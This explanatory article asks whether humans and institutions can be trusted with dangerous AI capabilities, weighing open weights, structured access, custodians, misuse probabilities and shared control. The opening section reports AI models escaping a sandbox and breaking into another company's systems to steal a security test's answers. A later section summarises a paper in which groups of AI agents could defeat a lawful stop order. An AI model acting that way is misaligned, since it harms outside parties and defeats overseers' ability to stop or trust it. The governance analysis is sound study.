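# Can humans be trusted with powerful AI? The evidence on handing dangerous capabilities to people and institutions

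## What it means to hand over a dangerous capability, and to whom

Whether people and institutions can be trusted to control powerful AI is a question in AI governance, the field that studies how societies direct and limit artificial intelligence. Alignment researchers instead study whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended. An AI system could follow every instruction and still do great harm if its owner were careless or hostile.

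Whether people can be trusted with powerful AI becomes a practical question once a developer has built a dangerous capability. A capability is something an AI system enables its holder to do. For example, if a model can find exploitable flaws in widely used software, a bank can run it on its own code to learn what to repair, but a thief can run it on the same code to learn how to break in. Specialists call such a capability dual-use because it serves both harmless and harmful ends, often by the same steps.

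Models with this capability exist. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Even if a developer could make such a model do only what its users ask, it would still have to decide who the users are.

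### Forms of handing over

A developer can hand over four different things, and it can undo some of these steps more easily than others.

| What changes hands | The flaw-finding model as an example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | The recipient runs and alters the model on its own machines | No, once copies are in circulation |
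| Hosted access | The recipient sends requests to a model on the developer's machines | Yes, for future use |
| Outputs | The developer runs the model on the recipient's software and sends the results | No, but the results cover only what the developer chose to run |
| A finding | The developer reports a single flaw to the software's maintainers | No, but the flaw loses its danger once users install the repair |

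Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Some 25 companies defended open weights in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but accepted that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. A developer can also give weights to only one recipient, such as a defence ministry. Whether it can take them back then depends on the recipient's honesty and on whether anyone has already stolen a copy.

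Hosted access becomes structured access when the developer sets limits, keeps logs and can cut users off. Access can be withdrawn quickly: in June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze overnight the most powerful models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). But cutting off a user does not undo a break-in that has already happened. Users can also gradually copy part of the capability through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and the developer cannot take back what they have copied.

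### The candidate custodians

A custodian is a person or institution that holds a dangerous capability and decides who may use it and for what. A custodian can give access to everyone, as Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, chose to do on 16 July 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ranked Kimi K3 among the most capable models anywhere, which makes it a frontier model. A custodian can also limit access through a trusted-access programme, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which reserves a stronger or less restricted model for vetted organisations. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at launch to partners whom the US government had vetted, then released it to the public.

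A national government might hold the weights, buy access, or see a model before anyone else does. An international body is the least developed option. The closest example may be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, agreed in July 2026 to set up in Shanghai. Lichtenberg described it as a rival to US-led governance of AI, so it would have to win trust on both sides before it could hold anything on behalf of the world.

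The remaining options are that only the developer has the capability or that nobody does, and the difference between them is smaller than it looks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. This comes close to nobody having the capability, but OpenAI still has the encrypted copy and presumably the key.

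Whoever is chosen to hold a dangerous capability won't be its only holder for long. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that today's hacking capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear ones, could be in open models within 18 months. A developer that withholds a model has more control over who gets the capability first, and for how many months, than over who eventually gets it. If any one of many developers can release a model on its own, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, which theorists call the unilateralist's curse.

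### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that one party has toward another it relies on. Trustworthiness is the competence, goodwill and accountability of the party relied on that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. People often treat the two as the same, which causes most of the confusion in debates about AI custodians.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Management scholars still use this definition. An AI developer needs less trust in its users if it logs every request and can close accounts, because these measures reduce its exposure. If it publishes the model's weights, it can do neither and has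 to rely on trust alone.

In the same model, trust depends on three qualities that the truster sees in the other party, and on the truster's general readiness to trust. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a brilliant engineer may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough for integrity, since a firm could consistently put profit above everything else. The three qualities vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

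With the flaw-finding model, a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity would lead to different failures. Ability includes protecting the weights from theft and noticing when something has gone wrong. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, and that delay required no ill will on OpenAI's part. Benevolence towards one group can mean harm to another. An intelligence agency may wish its own citizens well and for that reason keep a flaw secret, so that it can spy on foreigners who run the same software. Integrity shows only when following a rule means giving something up, such as a large contract for a use that the developer's policy forbids.

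Mayer and colleagues were describing perceptions, which can be wrong. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and distrusting the rest, rather than the usual goal of more trust. On her view, a fall in public confidence in AI companies is bad news only if the companies deserved that confidence.

Their model also concerns one identifiable party trusting another, but most candidate custodians are large organisations. *AI and Trust*, a 2023 talk by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's morals and reputation, from social trust, which is reliance on strangers and systems to behave predictably. An airline passenger knows nothing about the pilot's character and relies on the airline, its training and the law behind it. Schneier thinks people make a category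 error when they extend interpersonal trust to companies and treat a service as a friend. A likeable chief executive is therefore weak evidence about a company. Executives leave and owners change their minds, and outsiders can then rely only on whatever still binds the organisation. This is why the definition of trustworthiness above uses accountability in place of integrity, which would be enough for a person.

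The two accounts differ on what counts as trust. Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not trust, and that people can cooperate without trust when an outside power will punish cheating. By their standard, much of what Schneier calls social trust is cooperation under control. Under either definition, a custodian's good conduct under supervision tells an observer little about how it would behave without supervision. Schneier also notes that people must sometimes trust a powerful party because they have no alternative. Most of those a flaw-finding model could hurt are in this position, such as a hospital that never agreed to rely on the custodian of a model that can break its software.

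### What AI leaders proposed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that humanity will soon receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. He counts almost everyone who might be given that power among the dangers. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, including his own. A separate section covers individuals who might use AI to kill on a large scale.

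Amodei argues that governments have always needed many people to carry out repression, and that some of those people refuse. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. This is one route to power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. He would still arm democracies with AI for every defensive purpose except those that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose.

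Six months later, the argument had become urgent because Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had reached frontier-level performance, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Five public statements appeared between 14 and 28 July. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described the dispute as being over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

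Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers under government oversight. Developers of frontier models would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological risk and deception. Once the tests were shown to work, both open and closed models would have to pass them before deployment in the US, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis most fears a commercial and geopolitical race that outpaces anyone's understanding of the technology. His plan shifts much of the trust to the testers, who would get most of their funding from the companies they test. To address this conflict of interest, he proposes a board with a majority of independent members and, in time, secret tests that developers have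 no part in writing.

On 24 July, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, backed openness by sharing the open-weights letter. The list of signatories grew quickly to 235 companies by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use, and that many teams with open models will find and repair more flaws than a few companies can. Their main fear is a small number of closed providers, each a single point of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

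Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July, denying that he had ever sought a ban. His first fear is an authoritarian government with models stronger than America's, which would be equally dangerous whether or not anyone published the weights. To prevent that lead, he wants tighter controls on chips and on industrial-scale distillation. His second fear is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. To reduce that risk, he wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

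Amodei also disputed the signatories' central premise, that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years even when all goes well. The letter's examples come from software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in days, which strengthens his objection. He did not claim to have settled the question and wanted pre-release tests to decide it.

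Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for wide access in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. He wrote that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he said broad access would itself address many risks, including hacking, but left biological threats to coordination among governments and other institutions. His longer essay of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*, uses a thought experiment to argue that one person with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, whereas giving everyone such a hacker would end up making every system harder to break into. He thinks the worst case is a leading developer that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

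The thought experiment describes where things might settle but leaves out the transition, when an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Zuckerberg partly allows for this. Although he advocates access for everyone, he wants developers to give the government a head start in securing critical systems by providing it with engineers and unfinished versions of new models. He also promises a private mode in which Meta itself could not see what a user's AI agent does, which would remove some of the logging that makes hosted access safer than open weights. The newsletter Platformer objected more broadly that he had turned AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more pressing worry is whether anyone controls the systems.

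The petition "Pacing the Frontier", also of 28 July, addressed that worry. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted its text and counted 1,224 signatories from frontier AI companies. They fear that AI systems will soon automate AI research and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their reason was that any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although all would gain from restraint. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long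 warned of human extinction from AI, thought the petition played down the danger.

Huang, Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree less about the flaw-finding model than their slogans suggest. Huang wants closed frontier models as well as open ones, Amodei opposes a ban, and Zuckerberg would give the government early access. They disagree more about biology, and about whether to fear a few custodians more than many. Each man's proposal also suits his company's business. Nvidia sells chips to all comers, Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Meta plans to put AI agents in front of billions of users. They may still be right, but their statements are better evidence of what they fear than of who deserves trust.

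### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of better evidence on that point, all flawed. Theorists can show how a given arrangement of custodians would lead to harm, but they don't say how often it would happen, and their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The history of nuclear weapons, pathogens and hacking tools shows how people behaved over decades when the stakes were real. But part of that history is secret, and nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how much luck was involved. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a bomb requires rare material, while a model's weights can be copied onto a hard drive.

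Experimenters can vary power or oversight and watch what people do, but the participants are usually students or paid volunteers with little to gain or lose. Actual releases and restrictions of AI models bear most directly on the question, but there have been few of them, and the companies involved supply much of the information. The harmless release of one model is also weak evidence that a stronger successor would be safe to release. Lawsuits and political disputes force the disclosure of documents and show how custodians act under pressure, although each side picks the facts that help it win. Surveys measure trust, not trustworthiness, and answers change with the wording of the question.

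## Theoretical arguments about many people holding a dangerous capability

Huang and Zuckerberg want powerful AI to reach as many people as possible, and few of those people would use it to hurt anyone. The theoretical case against wide access is consistent with this, because it is based on the number of holders. If one misuse is enough for a disaster, the worst holder's conduct matters more than the average holder's.

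### The chance that at least one holder misuses it

Suppose that n people or organisations hold a capability, that each has the same probability p of misusing it over some period, and that no holder's conduct affects another's. One holder refrains with probability 1 − p. The probability that all of them refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one misuses the capability is

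1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5 per cent, the probability of at least one misuse is about 40 per cent with ten holders and more than 99 per cent with a hundred, even though 95 of the hundred would on average behave well. Misuse becomes more likely than not with fourteen holders. To keep the risk from a hundred holders at 5 per cent, a developer would have to find holders about a hundred times less likely to misuse the capability, with p near 0.05 per cent.

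Real holders are not independent. Suppose the hundred holders are police forces under one government, and they will misuse the capability if and only if that government orders it. If the chance of such an order is 5 per cent, the probability of any misuse is also 5 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for independent holders, but an order would lead all hundred forces to misuse the capability at once. The average number of misusers is five in both cases. AI could also create links between holders. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure may fail together.

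Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent for everyone, its average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one misuse among a hundred holders is about 50 per cent. Holders also influence one another, since a first attack may inspire imitators or bring a police crackdown. And the formula counts all misuses equally, although a thousand small frauds may do less damage than one epidemic.

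### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies to people who mean no harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers N actors who can each take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each wants only the common good and will act if the step seems to do more good than harm. Nobody knows the step's true value, V. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, which is equally likely to be positive or negative.

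If V is negative, nobody should act. An actor goes ahead by mistake when the error in its estimate pushes that estimate above zero. If p is the probability of that mistake, the chance that somebody goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. When V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four actors and about 97 per cent with twenty.

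The most optimistic actor decides because those who hold back cannot stop the one who goes ahead. Larger groups make this worse because the highest estimate rises further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average tends to stay close to the truth as errors cancel out. In the example, the highest of five errors averages about 1.16, which is enough to make a harmful step look beneficial. Auction theorists call the equivalent problem the winner's curse, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

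The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one actor can block a step, as with the veto held by each permanent member of the UN Security Council, the most pessimistic actor decides for everyone. Requiring every developer's consent before any of them releases a model would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

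- **Sharing evidence.** The actors pool their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if they cannot identify one another, or if sharing the data is itself the dangerous step.
- **Correcting one's own estimate.** An actor's decision matters only if everyone else has judged the step harmful, and their judgement is evidence that it is. In one worked example, an actor should go ahead only if the estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. Few real decisions come with such numbers.
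- **Deferring in action but not in opinion.** The actors obey existing laws, hold a majority vote or imagine how one would go. A vote follows the middle estimate instead of the highest.

Deference also has problems. If developers defer to national laws, the curse reappears among nations, and the most permissive nation decides. A vote among those able to take the step excludes anyone who thought it so dangerous that they never acquired the ability. This would seriously distort a vote on frontier AI, because scientists who refused to build such models would have no say.

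Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical evidence for the principle is also mixed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do harm, so he would have lost an imagined vote among them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Its main objection is that dissenters already face enough pressure to conform, including the threat of prison or lost promotions, and that another rule would slow progress almost everywhere.

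Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who were right better than those who were wrong. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Some of the counterexamples also fall outside the model, which is about actors who share a goal. A commenter on the LessWrong essay noted, for example, that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

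Others could test Semmelweis's handwashing and abandon it if it failed, whereas nobody could recall Austin's rabbits. The principle of conformity therefore applies most strongly to irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights. Ellsberg's leak was also irreversible and remains a hard case.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers what happens when some actors are not well-meaning. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not wise policy.

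Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered how to make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, idle students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Once people began blowing up cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and put whole populations under surveillance.

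For technologies that put mass destruction within almost anyone's reach, the argument has four steps:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce such a technology.
2. Human motives vary so widely that some people would use it to destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves.
3. No state can reliably stop every such person in advance, and no international body can make every state try.
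4. The devastation of civilisation is therefore extremely likely, unless the world gains much stronger means of prevention.

Bostrom calls the circumstances in steps 2 and 3 the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims that nobody has good grounds to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, but he does not claim that it contains one.

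Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He suggests that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Depending on the technology, devastating civilisation might take anywhere from one attacker to thousands, and in most of that range 4,000 would still be enough. If he is right, making people better behaved offers little protection once a capability has spread to everyone.

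The danger depends on both how easy a capability is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if such a project produced one small nuclear device, but a single project that produced a deadly enough germ could kill billions. Amodei made a similar distinction when he expressed more concern about open access to biological capabilities than the open-weights letter did.

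Bostrom thinks stopping all invention is neither realistic nor desirable, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also suggests partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories need not own the machines. He thinks only two remedies would give general protection. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual before an attack. His example is a compulsory tag for everyone, with cameras and microphones monitored by AI. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to restrain states and to make each of them police its own territory.

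He argues that the world may need to build these systems before it knows of a specific threat, because they would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. But he doesn't conclude that anyone should build them. He considers the possibility of a black ball one reason to do so, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also warns that despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that an ideology or special interest could permanently capture a world government. Preventing misuse by the many in this way would therefore require great trust in the few people who control the systems.

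The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts Bostrom's urn metaphor in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that technologies build on one another, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones lie and steer around them. He adds that the number of would-be destroyers is not fixed. Totalitarian rule may create more of them, in which case the surveillance Bostrom discusses could increase the threat it is meant to contain. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who betrays humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. A fictional example shows that this mechanism is conceivable but is not evidence that it is common.

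In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen offers a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even under present conditions. He does not claim to know which hypothesis is true, but he shows that physics alone does not determine the colour of a ball. For example, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on whether people's immune systems can make antibodies to it. Better defences could therefore turn a black ball grey. But Nielsen warns that markets supply too little protection, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

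### Information hazards

Ćirković's map could also help anyone looking for a weapon, which would make it an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several forms. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and so can an idea alone. The news that a nuclear bomb was possible helped other countries build one, because they knew the effort could succeed. Drawing attention to facts already in print can also make them more dangerous, because an attacker has many options and doesn't know which are most promising.

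All three forms can arise with an AI model that finds software flaws. Working code for a break-in is dangerous data. Rivals who hear that a model can break into a certain kind of system learn that the goal is within reach, even if the developer never releases the model. A public ranking of the weakest hospital networks would spare criminals the work of finding them.

Secrecy has its own problems. Clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and made it a bestseller. Bostrom also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets have a motive to exaggerate the danger of openness, because secrets give them status and power. Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance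 is often the greater danger.

### When openness helps defenders

Besides avoiding the harms of secrecy, openness may help people protect themselves using the same information that could help an attacker. The argument in the open-weights letter relies on this. International relations scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence–defence balance. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply this idea to a piece of knowledge by asking whether publishing it would help attackers or defenders more.

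How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which is also the basis of arguments about marginal risk, and then on whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts most, while a model's weights help people who could not afford to train one.

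For defenders, it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone at risk. In software, all three factors favor defenders. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. Researchers who discover flaws therefore have good reason to publish them, after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix.

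In biology, information that helps attackers often helps defenders less. Scientists still have no HIV vaccine after decades of work, so details that help someone make a comparable virus might give defenders nothing they could use. Physical objects can be just as hard to protect. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build stronger bunkers.

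Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research often resembles these harder cases more than it resembles software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which might still outweigh the loss of security.

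They wrote before AI models could find serious software flaws. Such models do not necessarily restore the case for openness, because releasing a model that finds flaws differs from publishing a single flaw. Researchers can wait to announce a flaw until the program's maker has repaired it. A released model gives attackers and defenders a continuing supply of flaws at the same time, so defenders gain only if they find flaws, repair them and install the updates faster than attackers can strike. A large software company may manage this, but a hospital with old equipment may be too slow.

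Supporters of release often add that someone else will soon publish a similar model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for any one researcher to publish, because every researcher could use the same excuse. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Non-proliferation

If defenders cannot keep up, the alternative is to limit how many actors hold the capability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat advanced AI as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They say rival powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but deterrence works poorly against terrorists. All states, even rivals, therefore share an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states.

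They propose three controls. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers, much as they track uranium. Developers would protect model weights from theft. AI companies would build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens. Chip controls and secure weights reduce the number of holders, n, while safeguards on hosted models reduce the chance, p, that any one user succeeds in misusing them.

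The comparison with uranium holds for training a frontier model, because that takes many chips, but it doesn't hold for copying a model whose weights are public. One developer willing to publish its weights, as Moonshot AI was with Kimi K3, can defeat everyone else's precautions, so non-proliferation can work only if it covers every developer near the frontier. Partial controls might still delay the spread long enough for defenders to prepare.

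### Which quantities matter

The arguments for and against wide access are easier to compare if the formula also includes s, the chance that an attempted misuse gets past all defences. The probability of at least one successful misuse is then 1 − (1 − ps)^n, and the average number of successes is n × p × s. If a release multiplies the number of holders by ten and leaves p unchanged, defenders must cut s to a tenth to keep that average the same. Zuckerberg in effect assumes that they can do better than this, at least for hacking, while critics of open biological models assume that they cannot.

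The average number of successful misuses and the damage from each are a reasonable guide to harms that society can absorb, such as most fraud. The chance of even one success matters more when society couldn't recover from the harm. Estimates of that chance are extremely sensitive to guesses about people. The table shows the chance of at least one success among independent holders, where p is the probability that a given holder succeeds in a misuse.

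| Chance that one holder succeeds | 100 holders | 10,000 holders | 1 million holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The theory doesn't determine which row is right. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same limit. They describe the risk as a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, but they note that neither side has an agreed unit of measurement, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction. A developer choosing between a hundred vetted companies and a million customers would need to know how likely each group is to misuse the model, how closely their failures are linked, and how much harm one successful misuse would do.

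## Theoretical arguments about a few people holding it

If a developer shares a capability with a hundred companies instead of a million customers, there are fewer potential misusers. But each of the hundred gains an advantage over everyone left out. The smaller the group, the larger that advantage and the more each member can gain from misuse. A small group also faces fewer checks. If one ministry has the only model that can find flaws in software, nobody else can use a similar model to check what it is doing, and the ministry may answer to the same leader as the police who would investigate it.

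### Designing institutions for knaves

Political theorists worked on this problem long before computers. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume defended the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. He wrote that a constitution that relies on the goodwill of rulers gives citizens no security.

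Hume admitted that the maxim that every man should be supposed a knave is "false in fact", but he defended it as a rule for designing governments because people behave worse in groups. They will do things for a party that they would be ashamed to do for themselves, since their own side is sure to approve. An AI company or a ministry could likewise do great harm even if nearly all its staff were honest in private and believed in its mission.

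He also thought that a body's formal powers could be a poor guide to what it would do. The House of Commons could have taken over the whole British system of government by refusing the king money. He thought it held back because the Crown had many offices to give away, so most members would have lost by seizing power. By the same reasoning, an outsider judging an AI company should look at both what its charter allows and what its engineers would lose by objecting to an order.

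James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, applied the maxim to the design of the United States government. He wanted to divide power among departments whose members had both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the other departments. Each department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and none should control another's pay. He accepted that other departments could appoint judges, because judges need special qualifications and, since they hold office permanently, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever chose them. A safety board whose members the chief executive appoints, pays and can dismiss meets none of Madison's conditions. It would meet one of them if the chief executive could appoint members but not remove them.

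Checks of this kind need people to carry them out, and those people may be knaves too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture, took up this old puzzle from the Roman poet Juvenal. If every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz thought it could end in several ways:

- Some guardians are honest and have enough power or standing to discipline the others. Hurwicz called them intervenors and thought them rare but real.
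- Voters can act as the highest guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption.
- Guards can watch one another in a circle. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.
- Ambition can do the work of honesty. In one of his examples, senior judicial officials set up a sting against a corrupt agency, which helped their own careers.

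Each solution depends on a condition that powerful AI could make harder to meet. Voters can punish only what they find out about, and a developer can keep an unreleased model secret. The circle fails if the guards collude, which is easier for a few people than for hundreds. Elections may also be too slow. The paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological development in under ten years, while many institutions keep to fixed schedules. At that speed, a four-year term would include about forty years' worth of new technology.

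### The arithmetic of shared control

Madison's insistence on separate appointments has a mathematical basis. Suppose a capability works only if two people each turn a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to misuse it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both are willing is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If each person instead held a separate copy of the capability, the chance of at least one misuse would be 19 per cent, nineteen times as high.

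Now suppose that both answer to the same superior. With probability c, the superior orders them to misuse the capability, and both obey. Without an order, each is willing with probability r, independently of the other. With k key-holders, the chance of misuse is

c + (1 − c) × r^k

Suppose c is 5 per cent. Then r must be about 5.3 per cent to keep each key-holder's overall chance at 10 per cent. The chance that both turn their keys is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², which is also about 5.3 per cent. The common superior makes misuse more than five times as likely, even though each key-holder's overall chance is still 10 per cent. Adding more keys barely reduces the risk, as the table shows for key-holders with the same 10 per cent overall chance.

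| Chance that the superior orders misuse | Misuse with two keys | Misuse with three keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent key-holders) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all the key-holders obey the same superior, adding more of them cannot reduce the risk of misuse below the chance that the superior orders it. Even without a shared superior, two officials may both turn their keys because they read the same false intelligence, or two engineers may do so because both would lose a fortune if their company fell behind.

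Shared control can also block legitimate uses. If two key-holders must both approve a use, and each independently refuses 10 per cent of legitimate ones by mistake, together they will block 19 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues described this veto problem as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. It matters most when a defender has to act within hours.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can get round the lock, and AI systems may hold some of the keys. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) consider a government that has several AI agents running its AI infrastructure. Civilian leaders keep their legal powers, and may own the machines, but can no longer make a system stop. In the paper's five-agent example, no single agent could defeat a lawful stop order from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations could. An inspector who tested each agent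 alone from that state would have found nothing wrong. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand, without an experiment, and make no claims about how often real systems are built this way or about any political outcome. Their example still shows that individually safe permissions can be unsafe together, even if no agent intends harm.

### AI-enabled coups

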